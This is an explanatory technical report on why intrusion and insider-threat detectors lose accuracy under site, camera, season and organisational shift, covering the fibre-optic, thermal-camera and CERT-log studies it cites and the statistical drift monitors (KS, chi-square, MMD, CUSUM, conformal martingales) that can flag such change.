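A fibre-optic perimeter sensor is a cable that runs along a fence or wall and carries laser light. *DUPLE* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a system in which a Michelson interferometer splits the light between two paths and recombines it. Vibration slightly changes the length of the fibre, which shifts one beam relative to the other, and the electronics convert that shift into a signal.

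The climber usually shakes the fence, and the fence shakes the cable. At each frequency *f*, the signal is roughly

*S*(*f*) = *H*(*f*) × *F*(*f*) + *N*(*f*),

where *F* is the force the climber applies, *N* is background noise, and *H* describes how strongly the structure and the cable's fastenings pass on vibration at that frequency. Slack wire mesh sways and rings after each movement. A concrete wall hardly moves, so the cable picks up much less. A loosely tied cable can rattle and add high frequencies that a tightly clipped one would not. A classifier trained on one fence sees only *S*, and has no way to separate the climber from the fence.

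He and colleagues compared climbing signals from a mesh fence, barbed wire, a wall and what they call a hangnail net. The signals differed in strength, frequency and pulse shape. To find out how much this matters, they used a leave-one-site-out test, training on all sites but one and testing on the site left out. Their first dataset has 707 recordings from two installations, a barbed-wire fence and a mesh fence, and covers four kinds of event: background, climbing, rain and smashing.

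Seven ordinary classifiers reached between 22 and 42 percent accuracy when tested on a site left out of training. Always guessing the most common event at each site would have averaged about 36 percent, and only two of the seven beat that. One small neural network recognised 77 percent of the smashes but none of the climbs or background recordings. The published results do not include scores for the same classifiers on a fence they had trained on, so they show that accuracy was low at a new site but not the size of any drop.

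Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, so none of these percentages is a probability of detection. If the classifier labels a climb as a smash, the alarm still sounds, but if it labels the climb as rain, a filter would probably suppress the alarm.

DUPLE, the method that He and colleagues propose, needs a few labelled recordings from the new site. One network processes the raw waveform and another processes a spectrogram, which shows how the frequencies change over time. Both networks stay the same at the new site. For each kind of event, the method groups the labelled examples into as many as three typical patterns, since an event such as climbing may produce more than one. It then compares a new recording with these patterns and uses 26 simple statistics of the signal, such as its energy, to set how much weight each network gets.

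With five labelled examples per event, DUPLE reached 63 percent accuracy on the first dataset. Ten examples raised this only to 64 percent. The labels cannot fully explain the improvement, because five competing methods that received the same number of examples scored between 32 and 50 percent. DUPLE still correctly named only 65 percent of the climbs. Staff can stage five climbs in an afternoon, but they have to wait for rain to collect examples of it.

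The second dataset covers three structures and three kinds of event. For each structure, He and colleagues report macro-F1, the unweighted average across kinds of event of a score that combines precision and recall. The table compares DUPLE with two other methods. ProtoNet also gets five examples but keeps one pattern per event. GroupDRO gets no labels from the new site and concentrates during training on the group with the worst results.

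| Site left out | GroupDRO | ProtoNet | DUPLE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mesh fence (first dataset) | 56% | 23% | 60% |
| Barbed wire (first dataset) | 41% | 34% | 66% |
| Hangnail net | 89% | 71% | 95% |
| Railing | 60% | 70% | 82% |
| Wall | 56% | 55% | 52% |

DUPLE did best everywhere except on the wall, where it came last of the three. A firm that had tested it only on the net and the railing could reasonably have expected it to do well on a wall too.

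He and colleagues report that DUPLE's advantage is statistically significant over 1,000 test rounds. However, every round draws on the same few installations, so 1,000 rounds are no better than a handful for predicting performance at a new site. For that purpose, the sample size is three. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the mean of 95, 82 and 52 runs from about 21 percent to beyond 100, so three sites are too few for a useful estimate. One of the researchers also holds shares in the company that supplied the data, though the paper says the company had no part in the analysis.

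The tests also don't measure an alarm rate. The recordings are separate samples, each about three seconds long, and a sensor that runs all day produces 28,800 stretches of that length. A classifier that judged every stretch could get only one of them wrong each day and stay within the NRC's design goal of one nuisance alarm a day. DUPLE misclassified 31 percent of the background recordings in the first dataset. A real installation would discard quiet stretches first, and some of the errors would be harmless because they would only mistake background for rain, but a score on selected clips doesn't show how many alarms would remain.

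### Another camera, another background

A detector can also lose accuracy when a site changes its camera. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, used recordings of the same drone flights in Hamburg from two thermal cameras, made by FLIR and InfraTec. They trained a detector on each camera's footage and measured mAP at a lenient overlap threshold of 0.25. On InfraTec footage, the FLIR-trained detector scored 0.459, against 0.690 for the InfraTec-trained one. On FLIR footage, the InfraTec-trained detector scored 0.614, against 0.625 for the FLIR-trained one. The cameras also had different viewpoints, which may explain some of the difference, but switching between them could apparently lower the score by a third or hardly at all, depending on which camera came first.

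Changing the whole dataset had larger and more surprising effects. A detector trained on CST, a large and varied collection, scored 0.747 on its own test footage but only 0.010 on LRDDv3, which was filmed from the air and stored in false colour. A detector trained on LRDDv3 scored 0.746 on the Hamburg footage, compared with 0.685 for the detector trained in Hamburg, so local training data are not always the best available. The Hamburg-trained detector scored higher when the test required more exact boxes, partly because it had learned how that dataset's labellers drew them.

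Lenhard and colleagues also warn that even their best configurations missed more than 40 percent of drones. That figure comes from training and testing on CST, so it does not measure how much detectors lose when they move to another site. Of seven detectors, the one with the fewest misses missed 42 percent of the drones, and 37 percent of its detections were false. The misses are counted frame by frame, and a drone missed in one frame may be caught in the next, so the share of flights missed would probably be lower.

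One detector missed 12 percent of drones in scenes over water, 22 percent against the sky and 68 percent in urban scenes, so it could perform very differently at a port than at a city-centre ministry. It missed 65 percent where thermal crossover had reduced the contrast, compared with 38 percent elsewhere. Urban scenes made up 21 percent of the training frames and 37 percent of the test frames, so the test included some shift even though both sets came from one dataset.

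In one sequence, the detector lost a drone just after the overall contrast jumped, although the drone was still visible. Lenhard and colleagues attribute the jump to automatic gain control, in which the camera rescales the picture. A firmware update that changed this rescaling could therefore shift the data even if the weather, site and hardware stayed the same.

### The New York subway scanners

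Public field results that can be compared with an earlier test figure are hard to find. In 2024, New York City tested Evolv weapons scanners at 20 subway stations. According to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, a four-sentence police statement reported 2,749 scans and 118 false positives, a rate of 4.29 percent. CBS News reports that the scanners found 12 knives and no guns. If each knife came from a separate alarm, about 9 percent of the alarms were true positives.

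These figures do not show whether the scanners did worse in the subway than in earlier tests, because the coverage gives no comparable rate from before the pilot. amNewYork notes that it is unclear whether the false alarms concerned knives or firearms. There is also no count of weapons the scanners missed, so the probability of detection is unknown. Even a detection rate claimed by the company might not have been reliable, because Fortune (2024) reported that the company had been accused of doctoring software test results to make its scanners look more effective.

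### Splitting the data by season and site

Developers often validate a detector by holding out a random sample of their recordings. This is a very weak test for video. The harbour clips have one frame per second, so a random split can put one frame in the training data and the next in the test data, with the same people in almost the same places. Most studies of fibre-optic sensors also use random splits or a single site, according to He and colleagues.

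Setting aside whole days for testing removes the near-duplicates, but a test day in February only measures performance in February. A developer with a full year of recordings can leave out one season at a time, train on the rest, and report each season's score separately. A yearly average can hide periods when the detector performs poorly. The day-trained baseline at the harbour averaged 0.091 over the year but scored half that in September.

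Two precautions make such a test more realistic. The developer should choose the alarm threshold on the training seasons and keep it for the season left out, since an operator can't know the right threshold for a future winter. Also, nobody should use the season left out to choose between designs, which the contestants at the harbour were able to do.

The split between training and test sites should follow whatever changes the signal, such as the structure, the way the cable is attached, and the make and settings of the camera. Two mesh fences built by the same contractor may provide little more evidence than one. If a supplier wants to sell to sites with concrete walls, the useful test keeps every wall out of the training data and measures performance on those walls.

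The number of sites then matters more than the number of recordings. The calculation used for the walk tests also applies here, with each site as one trial. To show with 95 percent confidence that a detector would pass at 90 percent of similar sites, it would have to pass at about 30 randomly chosen sites without a failure. The fibre-optic study had five installations in two separate datasets.

Season and site can also change together. The harbour recordings cover several seasons but only one site, and the fibre-optic recordings cover several structures but don't compare seasons. DUPLE's five labelled examples came from the same pool of recordings as its test examples, so both may well have been recorded in the same weather. A new customer's labelled examples would come from the week of installation. A more realistic test would take the labelled examples from July and score the detector on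 January recordings from the same fence.

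## Do insider-threat detectors tested on synthetic logs work on real ones?

Employee logs are hard to obtain because they contain private information and companies rarely release them, so most researchers test insider-threat detectors on the logs of a simulated company. Detectors that did well on one simulated company have lost most of their precision on a second company from the same simulator. Few trials have used real logs, and none of those described below gives a detection rate for real insiders.

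### The simulated company

The usual test data come from the CERT Division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which built them with the company ExactData and funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. The simulated attackers in the data include traitors and people who use someone else's account. The division also keeps a database of more than 1,000 real insider cases, according to *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020), a survey of the field.

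The designers combined several models to produce the ordinary activity. *Dynamic Insider Threat Detection Based on Adaptable Genetic Programming* (Le, Zincir-Heywood and Heywood, 2019) lists connection graphs, topic models, behavioural models and psychometric models. Roughly, a connection graph determines who writes to whom, a topic model what the e-mails are about, and a behavioural model when people log in or copy a file. The psychometric model scores each employee on five personality traits. The software draws each day's harmless events at random from such models, producing about 500 days of logins, web visits, e-mails, file copies and use of removable drives, starting in January 2010.

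Experts then inserted the malicious acts by hand, according to *Insight-LLM* (2025). Release 6.2 has five scenarios. One employee starts logging in after hours, uses a removable drive, uploads data to Wikileaks and leaves the organization. Another looks for work with competitors and takes data on a thumb drive. A system administrator steals a supervisor's password with a keylogger, which records keystrokes, and sends an alarming mass e-mail. A fourth employee logs in to another user's machine and e-mails files home over three months. The fifth, affected by layoffs, uploads documents to Dropbox.

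*Insider Detection using Deep Autoencoder and Variational Autoencoder Neural Networks* (2021) lists ten releases of the data, which differ greatly in how common insiders are.

| Release | Employees | Malicious insiders | Share of employees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.2 | 1,000 | 70 | 7% |
| 5.1 | 2,000 | 4 | 0.2% |
| 5.2 | 2,000 | 99 | 5% |
| 6.2 | 4,000 | 5 | 0.125% |

Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues argue in *Facade* (2024), a paper on Google's own detector, that random sampling makes simulated harmless employees too predictable. Real staff behave in more varied ways, so a false-positive rate measured on CERT data is probably too low. CERT is synthetic, but *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) describes it as a real enterprise dataset and uses it to test whether a method generalises beyond simulation.

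### What 131 studies did with the data

*The Cert Dataset Decade* (Jurišić and Tomičić, 2026) reviewed 131 peer-reviewed studies that applied machine learning to CERT data between 2013 and 2025. Nearly half used release 4.2, and fewer than a quarter used release 6.2. Jurišić and Tomičić call the outcome a "performance bubble", in which published scores overstate how well the methods would work in practice.

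A high ratio of insiders to employees can by itself inflate a detector's score. A detector that finds 80 percent of insiders and wrongly flags 1 percent of other employees would have a precision of 86 percent on release 4.2 and 9 percent on release 6.2. Its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of insiders found, would fall from 0.83 to 0.16.

The review discusses class balancing, data splits and metrics but gives no counts for them. Balancing is popular because many classifiers learn poorly when one class is rare. Researchers discard harmless examples or add artificial malicious ones, often with SMOTE, which creates a new example between two similar existing ones. *MambaITD* (2025) applies SMOTE only to the training data, so the test data is unchanged. If researchers also discard harmless examples from the test data, they raise precision without improving the detector. Jurišić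 and Tomičić found that studies differ in their ratio of harmless to malicious examples and in how they divide the data, with no consistency in either, and say this makes it nearly impossible to tell which method is best.

The choice of period can also help a detector. For release 6.2, *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) kept only the months with insider activity, mostly July to September 2010, before splitting the data 70 to 30. An operator would have to know already when the attacks took place to make that selection.

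Most studies now use F1 or the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead of plain accuracy, which would be 99.9 percent on release 6.2 for a detector that never flagged anyone. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Few studies report how long detection took or how many alerts an analyst would have to read to find one insider.

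Jurišić and Tomičić did not rerun any detectors, so they could not separate the effect of rare insiders from the effect of a poor data split.

### How a random split inflates a score

Release 5.2 contains 30 insiders who look for a new job and then steal data. *Machine learning based Insider Threat Modelling and Detection* (Le and Zincir-Heywood, 2019) reports 863 malicious user-days for them, or about 29 each. Suppose a researcher shuffles all the user-days and puts 80 percent of them into the training data.

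1. About 23 of one insider's malicious days end up in the training data and about 6 in the test data. The chance that a given test day has no companion from the same attack in training is 0.2²⁸, which is practically zero.
2. The features describe the person as well as the activity, because researchers often include role and department. The classifier can learn that this person's role, department and recent habits together mean "malicious".
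3. In the test, the classifier gets six more days from the same person and the same attack, and it labels them correctly.
4. The researcher counts six detections, although the classifier might miss the next insider, who has another role and other habits.

Let *m* be the share of malicious test days that the classifier recognises only because it has seen the same attack before, and let *r* be its probability of detecting a day from a new attack. The measured detection rate is then

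*m* + (1 − *m*)*r*.

If *m* is 0.7 and *r* is 0.4, the test shows 82 percent and the next insider faces a detector that catches 40 percent.

Data from harmless days leaks in the same way. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of detectors that use records of system activity, points out that random splits mix future behaviour into the training data. If an office changed its software in March, a classifier tested on data from that month would already have trained on examples from April. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, cites experiments in which shuffled data gave substantially higher F1 and AUC than data in time order. The gap grew when neighbouring records were more alike and when each feature covered a longer period.

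### Splitting by time, person and company

In a *time-ordered split*, the detector is trained on earlier dates and tested on later ones. *Insight-LLM*, for example, uses data from 2010 for training and validation and from the first half of 2011 for testing. This keeps later data out of training, but an attack that continues over New Year appears on both sides of the split. As with seasons, the alarm threshold and any averages used to scale the features must come from the training period alone.

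A *user-separated split* puts all of a person's days in either the training set or the test set, so every insider in the test is new to the detector. This requires many insiders, and Release 6.2 has only five. Even if a detector found each of them after training on the other four, the formula for walk tests would give a lower bound of only 0.55 on the probability of detection.

A *cross-version split* trains on one simulated company and tests on another, much like a leave-one-site-out test for fences.

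*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained the same kind of model twice on network traffic, once with each recording session kept whole on one side of the train-test split and once with the traffic shuffled. Shuffling raised the share of attack traffic that the model found from 80.6 to 93.5 percent, but macro-F1 hardly changed, at about 88 percent, because false alarms also increased. With behavioural features only, the share found rose from 89 to 94 percent while precision fell from 87 to 73 percent. A random split can therefore make detection look better while the overall score looks the same or worse. Because these results come from network traffic, the size of these effects may not carry over to employee logs.

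A detector whose features included calendar timestamps found more than 99 percent of attacks under both splits, because the date alone was enough to identify them. Keeping sessions whole when splitting the data does not stop a detector from relying on the date.

Le and Zincir-Heywood ran the same trained models on employee logs from three simulated companies. They trained the models on 400 employees from the first 37 weeks of release 5.2, including about a third of that release's insiders, and tested them on the later weeks, which contained 65 other insiders. They then ran the models on release 5.1, which simulates a similar organisation, and on release 6.2, which simulates a different one. The table gives the results, averaged over five runs, for a random forest, a model that takes a vote among many decision trees. The forest classified user-days, each of which covers one employee's activity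 on one day.

| Test data | Insiders detected | Harmless employees flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release 5.2, later weeks | 80% of 65 | 0.3% | 90% |
| Release 5.1 | 60% of 4 | 0.5% | 19% |
| Release 6.2 | 56% of 5 | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Precision fell partly because insiders were rarer in release 6.2. Even if the forest had kept its error rates from release 5.2, its precision would have fallen to about 24 percent. It fell further, to below 3 percent, mostly because the false-positive rate rose more than eightfold in the new company. The lower detection rate may be chance, since it is based on five insiders. The rise in false positives is less likely to be chance, since the forest flagged about 100 harmless employees and would have flagged 12 at the old rate.

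Other models performed even worse. Logistic regression, a simpler method, flagged 86 percent of the harmless employees in release 6.2 when it classified individual login sessions. Le and Zincir-Heywood conclude that a model trained at one organisation can serve only as a first step at another, and that better accuracy requires a new model.

Their detection rates also use a lenient standard, counting an insider as detected if the model flags any one of that person's days. On release 5.2, the forest flagged only 37.5 percent of malicious user-days.

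Le and colleagues made a similar comparison from release 4.2 to release 5.2. The share of malicious sessions detected fell from 16 to 5 percent for a random forest and from 26 to 9 percent for a neural network. Almost half of the malicious sessions in the second test came from a scenario absent from release 4.2, so the drop reflects both a new company and a new kind of attack.

All these companies come from one simulator. A real company probably differs more from release 5.2 than release 6.2 does.

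### Ranking people instead of days

Even with a careful split, a score may not reflect what people do. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) trained a language model on written summaries of harmless employees' days. The anomaly score was how badly the model predicted the text of a new day. That text described the day's activity, but also the calendar and the person, including their department and personality.

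On release 4.2, the full score ranked an insider's malicious days above the same insider's harmless days with an AUC of 0.68. When Angdembay counted only the errors in predicting activity, the AUC rose to 0.85. The usual AUC pools all employees, and 99.5 percent of its comparisons are between two different people, so it barely measures how well a detector picks which of one person's days to investigate.

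Replacing a person's profile with someone else's also made identical activity harder for the model to predict. An employee who moves to another department might therefore get a higher score for doing the same work. Angdembay had to correct the incident dates in the released data, so earlier studies that relied on those dates may contain labelling errors.

### One known insider among 16,000 employees

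*Validating an insider threat detection system*, by Agrafiotis, Erola and colleagues, describes how a University of Oxford group tested its detector first on synthetic data and then at a multinational technology company. The detector builds a profile of each employee's normal activity. It then uses principal component analysis, which condenses many related measurements into a few, and raises an alert when a day's activity is far from the profile. The company had already prosecuted one insider, who had confessed. The researchers wanted to know whether their system would identify that person from the logs for autumn 2014.

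The researchers never saw the company's logs. The anonymised data stayed on a machine at headquarters, and only the head of security had access. The researchers uploaded code to a separate machine, and the company ran it and reported the number of alerts of each type and severity. The company gave dates only for the insider's alerts and did not reveal what the insider had done.

Much of the original design did not fit the company's data. The largest synthetic test had 300 employees and 20,000 log entries a day, while the company had 16,000 employees and more than 750,000 file-access entries a day. The company's entries were also out of order and did not include employees' roles. The group limited the test to file-access logs and kept only entries from authenticated users, which reduced the volume to 44,000 a day. It also had to define new measures of abnormal behaviour, because the real records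 had different fields.

The first run used December data, with seven days as the baseline. It produced about 4,000 alerts for 3,000 employees, about 1,000 of them in the most severe class. After talking to the head of security, the group added features such as the number of files an employee opened for the first time, and kept three condensed measurements instead of two. Alerts fell to about 2,700, with 297 in the most severe class.

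The run on September and October, when the insider was active, produced 129,797 alerts for about a quarter of the staff. The most severe class had 42,420 alerts and included none of those that Agrafiotis and colleagues report for the insider, so an analyst who started with that class would have had to read all of it before reaching any of them. But on 29 September the insider set off 12 alerts, one of every type. Employees with any alerts averaged about one every two days, and nobody else had so many types in such a short time.

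This is encouraging, but the group noticed the pattern in a case whose answer it already knew. A fair test would fix the rule in advance and apply it to the next insider. A single insider is also too few to estimate a useful detection rate. The group could not measure the false-positive rate exactly either, because an alert about another employee might have flagged an undiscovered attack.

The workload also varied, with the improved system raising roughly 100 alerts a day in December and more than 2,000 a day in September and October. Agrafiotis and colleagues do not explain the difference, and the settings may have changed between the runs. Still, a company that based its staffing on the December figure could have been overwhelmed in a month like October.

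### Staged acts in real logs

For PRODIGAL, a research system from DARPA's ADAMS (Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales) programme, a red team (people playing the opponent) inserted malicious acts into real activity logs instead. Le and Zincir-Heywood mention several methods that researchers applied to such logs, including hidden Markov models, which treat activity as a sequence of unobserved states, and Gaussian mixtures, which describe normal behaviour as a set of overlapping clusters. Agrafiotis and colleagues describe a similar test, in which researchers ran seventeen algorithms on data from employees' laptops and treated everything they had not inserted as normal.

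This design lets researchers measure how many alerts real working habits produce and whether staged acts stand out against them. Researchers cannot measure the detection rate for real insiders, because the red team chooses the acts, or learn how common real insiders are. If the detector flags a real insider in the background data, that counts as a false positive. Inserted records may also be too easy to find because they add events to a full day's activity, whereas a real thief would have less time for ordinary work that day.

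Google's Facade, a larger example in use since 2018, monitors access to documents, database tables and internal web services. One neural network summarises the employee's role, team and meetings, and others summarise the resource by who has used it before. Facade scores each access by the distance between the two summaries. It trains on activity that Google assumes is harmless and on artificial mismatches between people and resources.

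Kantchelian and colleagues tested Facade on staged attacks mixed with real activity and report that it falsely flagged fewer than 0.01 percent of users a day. With 100,000 employees, that would be at most ten people, which matches their budget of ten audits a day. They acknowledge that keeping false positives this low means missing more attacks. They also report that Facade uncovered several unsuspected malicious events in its first weeks. These discoveries are better evidence than any simulation that the system can find real threats, but all the figures come from the company itself, and they do not show how many threats the system missed.

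Kantchelian and colleagues also claim that Facade is robust to distribution shift and does not need frequent retraining. This is plausible for new staff, because the system can compare an employee's access with their team's on the first day, before they have any history.

### Why logs drift

After a merger, employees open the other company's files for the first time, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar files may flag employees at both companies. Facade has a filter that should help, because it discards suspicious events when several people with similar colleagues use similar resources at about the same time. The filter is based on the assumption that an attacker can't easily take over several accounts at once.

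A system migration can change the logs even when employees behave as before. If the new server logs opening, reading and closing a file as three events where the old one logged one, the count of file events triples. If a feature's source disappears, the feature may drop to zero, which makes it look as if the employee has stopped working.

Remote work changes login times and locations. Agrafiotis and colleagues mention shifting working hours in a multinational as one reason a quarter of the staff had alerts. Remote work also means that computer logins no longer always have matching badge records. A login without a badge swipe used to suggest a stolen password, but it is normal for someone working at home, so this is a concept shift.

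When a software agent acts under an employee's account, the log mixes the agent's behaviour with the employee's. Suppose an employee opens an average of 20 files a day, with a standard deviation of 5. If they steal 60 extra files one day, that day's total is 12 standard deviations above the average. The employee then starts using an agent that opens another 200 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 150. At first, a typical day is 40 standard deviations above the old baseline and causes an alert. Once the baseline has adapted, the standard deviation is about 150, so 60 stolen files add only 0.4 standard deviations, too few to stand out. Recording the agent's actions separately would avoid this if the software labels them reliably.

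None of the log studies described here measured how much remote work or agents changed a detector's error rate. Researchers cannot measure this with the CERT data, because its simulated logs end in mid-2011.

### A simulated merger

*A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) includes a simulated test of drift. Its detector is a committee of 25 members, which can be automated detectors, sets of rules or human reviewers. Each member uses the logs to estimate whether an employee is loyal, negligent, disgruntled or malicious, building on its estimates from previous days. It then recommends doing nothing, monitoring the employee, escalating the case or suspending access. For medium-risk cases with signs of a coordinated attack, the system adopts the median recommendation, so a faulty minority cannot push the outcome beyond what the sound members recommend. The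 "equilibrium" in the title means that nobody gains by departing from the recommended behaviour for a single step.

The researchers used release 6.2, which has 5 malicious users among 4,000, and simulated how users would react to interventions. At best, the committee caught 28.3 percent of malicious users (one or two people) before they removed any data, while 1.54 percent of harmless users (about 62 people) received an intervention. In the same setting, Transformer-UBS, a detector developed on release 4.2 in *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025), missed every malicious user, even after training on data with the same ratio of insiders as release 6.2.

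For the drift test, the researchers changed the harmless users' behaviour on day 5, 10 or 15 of a run of about 30 days. They moved the average of each signal, which lies between 0 and 1, by 0.12 and added some noise. They left the attacks unchanged and described the shift as a stylised merger or system migration. The average time to detection stayed bounded for all three dates, but false positives increased with the time users spent under the new conditions.

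Such an increase is likely because the researchers count a harmless user as a false positive if they ever receive an intervention, so the total grows every day. Suppose a harmless user's daily chance of receiving one is 0.05 percent before the shift and 0.2 percent after it. Over 30 days without a shift, about 1.5 percent of harmless users would be affected.

| Days before the shift | Days after it | Harmless users affected |
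| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 15 | 3.7% |
| 10 | 20 | 4.4% |
| 5 | 25 | 5.1% |

In this example, the detector gets worse only once, on the day of the shift, and the extra false positives come from leaving it in use afterwards.

The detection-time result is weaker evidence. The 30-day run caps the measured detection time, and the average presumably leaves out insiders who never triggered an intervention. The drift test also used only two repetitions. Above all, a real insider would go through the merger too, with new files, colleagues and perhaps software, so the malicious behaviour would change along with normal behaviour.

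## How can an operator tell that the inputs have changed?

A company usually knows about a merger before it happens, but it gets no notice when a camera slowly loses focus or an update changes how a server records file access. A *drift monitor* is a statistical check that compares recent inputs or outputs with a reference and signals a change. It needs no labelled examples of attacks, so an operator can run it every day. It can only show that the data look different, so the operator needs other methods to find out whether the detector now misses more intruders.

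### From a reference period to a signal

Most drift monitors follow the same procedure:

1. Choose a reference period in which the detector worked, such as the weeks around the acceptance test.
2. Reduce each image or log to something easy to compare. For a camera, this could be the average brightness or an *embedding*, a list of numbers with which a neural network summarises the picture. For logs, it could be the number of events of each type. The detector's own scores work for both.
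3. Compute a distance between the recent data and the reference.
4. Set a threshold that the distance would seldom exceed if nothing had changed.
5. Decide in advance who does what when the distance exceeds it.

*Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes the usual statistical approach as reducing the data in this way and then applying a *two-sample test*, which estimates how unlikely the difference between two sets of data would be if both came from the same distribution.

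The choice of reference period affects which changes an operator can detect. If the operator always compares this week's images with last week's, a camera that loses one percent of its sharpness a week never shows much change. A fixed reference from July reveals the slow loss but also flags the seasonal change every autumn. An operator with more than a year of data can compare new images with both last week's and those from the same month of the previous year.

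*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package, treats a signal as accumulated evidence of change and leaves retraining or recalibration as a separate decision. The easiest response is to look first for a cause, such as a dirty lens, new firmware or a log source that has stopped sending.

### Comparing two batches of data

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares one numerical feature at a time. Let *F*₀(*z*) be the share of reference values at or below *z*, and *F*₁(*z*) the same share for the recent values. The distance is the largest gap between the two curves:

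*D* = max over *z* of |*F*₀(*z*) − *F*₁(*z*)|.

For *n* reference values and *m* recent ones, the threshold for *D* at the 1 percent level is about 1.63 × √((*n* + *m*)/(*nm*)). With 1,000 reference logins and 200 recent ones, the threshold is 0.126. If 60 percent of logins used to happen by 9 a.m. and only 45 percent do now, *D* is at least 0.15 and the monitor signals a change.

The formula assumes independent values, but video frames are not independent. A camera that records one frame a second produces 86,400 frames a day. If an operator compares two days and treats every frame as independent, the threshold falls below 0.008, and slightly thicker cloud is enough to trigger a signal. Using one value per hour or per day comes closer to independence.

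When an operator compares several features between validation and deployment data, some will differ by chance. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a comparison of methods for detecting shift, uses the *Bonferroni correction*, which tests each of *K* features at the level α/*K*. This keeps the overall chance of a false signal at or below α regardless of how the features depend on each other, but it makes each test less sensitive.

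Log events fall into categories, so they need a different distance. *Pearson's chi-square* compares the share *p*ᵢ of each category in a recent window with its reference share *q*ᵢ. Divided by the number of events in the window, it is

*X* = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)² / *q*ᵢ.

*RankShift* (Ahmed, 2026) gives an example in which failed sign-ins stay at 100 a minute while one source grows from 2 to 30 percent of them. The count doesn't change, but this source alone contributes 0.28²/0.02 = 3.92 to a total of 4.00, so the calculation also identifies the cause. Dividing by *q*ᵢ makes changes in rare categories count for much more than equal changes in common ones. A rise from 1 to 6 percent adds 0.25, whereas a rise from 40 to 45 percent adds only about 0.006.

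Ahmed sets the threshold by ranking. He computes *X* for *n* harmless calibration windows and gives a new window the p-value

(1 + number of calibration windows with an equal or higher *X*) / (*n* + 1).

With *n* calibration windows, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so a signal at the 1 percent level requires at least 99 windows. If each window is a day, collecting them takes more than three months, and the season changes in that time.

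Image embeddings have many dimensions, and a shift may alter how the dimensions vary together while each one alone looks the same. *Maximum mean discrepancy* compares them jointly. It uses a similarity function *k* that is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 for distant ones, such as exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/2σ²), where σ sets how close counts as similar. If *x* and *x*′ are reference images and *y* and *y*′ recent ones, then

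MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*).

Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 among the reference images, 0.58 among the recent images and 0.45 between the two groups. MMD² is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.28. If both groups came from the same distribution, all three averages would be about equal and MMD² would be close to zero. *MAGDiff* (2023) notes that such joint tests do not necessarily work better than testing each dimension separately.

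No simple table gives a threshold for MMD, or for a comparison of the detector's scores. A *permutation test* obtains one from the data. For detector scores, it works like this:

1. Sort the old and new scores into the same bins, which gives two histograms *P* (new) and *Q* (old).
2. Compute a distance between them, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *P*ᵢ ln(*P*ᵢ/*Q*ᵢ).
3. Pool all the scores, shuffle them, deal them back into two groups of the original sizes and compute the distance again.
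4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of distances at least as large as the real one, with the real one included in the count.

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) uses 100 shuffles, so its p-values cannot go below 1/101, or about 1 percent. Shuffling also treats all scores as interchangeable. Neighbouring video frames share the same weather and people, so an operator should shuffle whole days of video.

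### Adding up small increases

A daily comparison discards what happened the day before. If nuisance alarms in a zone rise from 2 to 5 a day, no single day looks alarming, since a zone that averages 2 will sometimes have 5 by chance. A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, adds up the excess instead:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*),

where *x*ₜ is the day's count and *k* is a reference value between the old rate and the new one. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for events that occur independently at a constant rate, the best reference value for a change from 2 to 5 is

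*k* = (5 − 2)/ln(5/2) ≈ 3.27.

At 2 alarms a day, the sum falls by about 1.3 a day on average and keeps returning to zero. At 5 a day, it rises by about 1.7 a day and crosses a limit of 7 in about four days.

| Day | Nuisance alarms | Cumulative sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the change | 2 | 0 |
| Before the change | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 7 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 7.9 (signal) |

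The limit also determines how often the sum gives a false signal. A limit of 7 here corresponds to data that are 2.5⁷, or about 610, times as likely under the new rate as under the old. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) gives a general result for procedures of this kind, which implies that the average wait for a false signal is at least 610 days. A plain daily limit of 8 alarms would give a false signal about every 900 days, but would take seven or eight days on average to detect the rise.

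CUSUM has to be tuned in advance to a particular change. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) criticizes the classical version for making strong assumptions about the data before and after the change. With *k* at 3.27, the sum still tends to drift slightly down when alarms rise from 2 a day to 3, so it crosses the limit of 7 only after a chance run of high counts, which takes about 50 days on average. Rain is a bigger problem, because one wet day with 40 nuisance alarms pushes the sum past 7 even though the sensor hasn't changed. An operator can subtract the number of alarms expected for the day's weather, if the site has enough records to estimate it.

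Operators also need to watch for a fall in nuisance alarms, using a second sum that tracks decreases. A camera with a dirty lens misses rabbits as well as people, so its nuisance alarms fall and it appears to have improved when its detection has become worse.

### Betting against "no change"

If the data never change, testing every day at the 1 percent level gives a 97 percent chance of at least one false signal in a year. *Conformal test martingales* avoid this by modeling the monitoring as a series of bets that the data have changed.

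Each new observation gets a score, such as its distance from the nearest training image. Its *conformal p-value* is the rank of that score among all scores so far, expressed as a number between 0 and 1, with ties broken at random. If the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, every rank is equally likely. Repeated values near 1 suggest that recent images lie unusually far from the training data.

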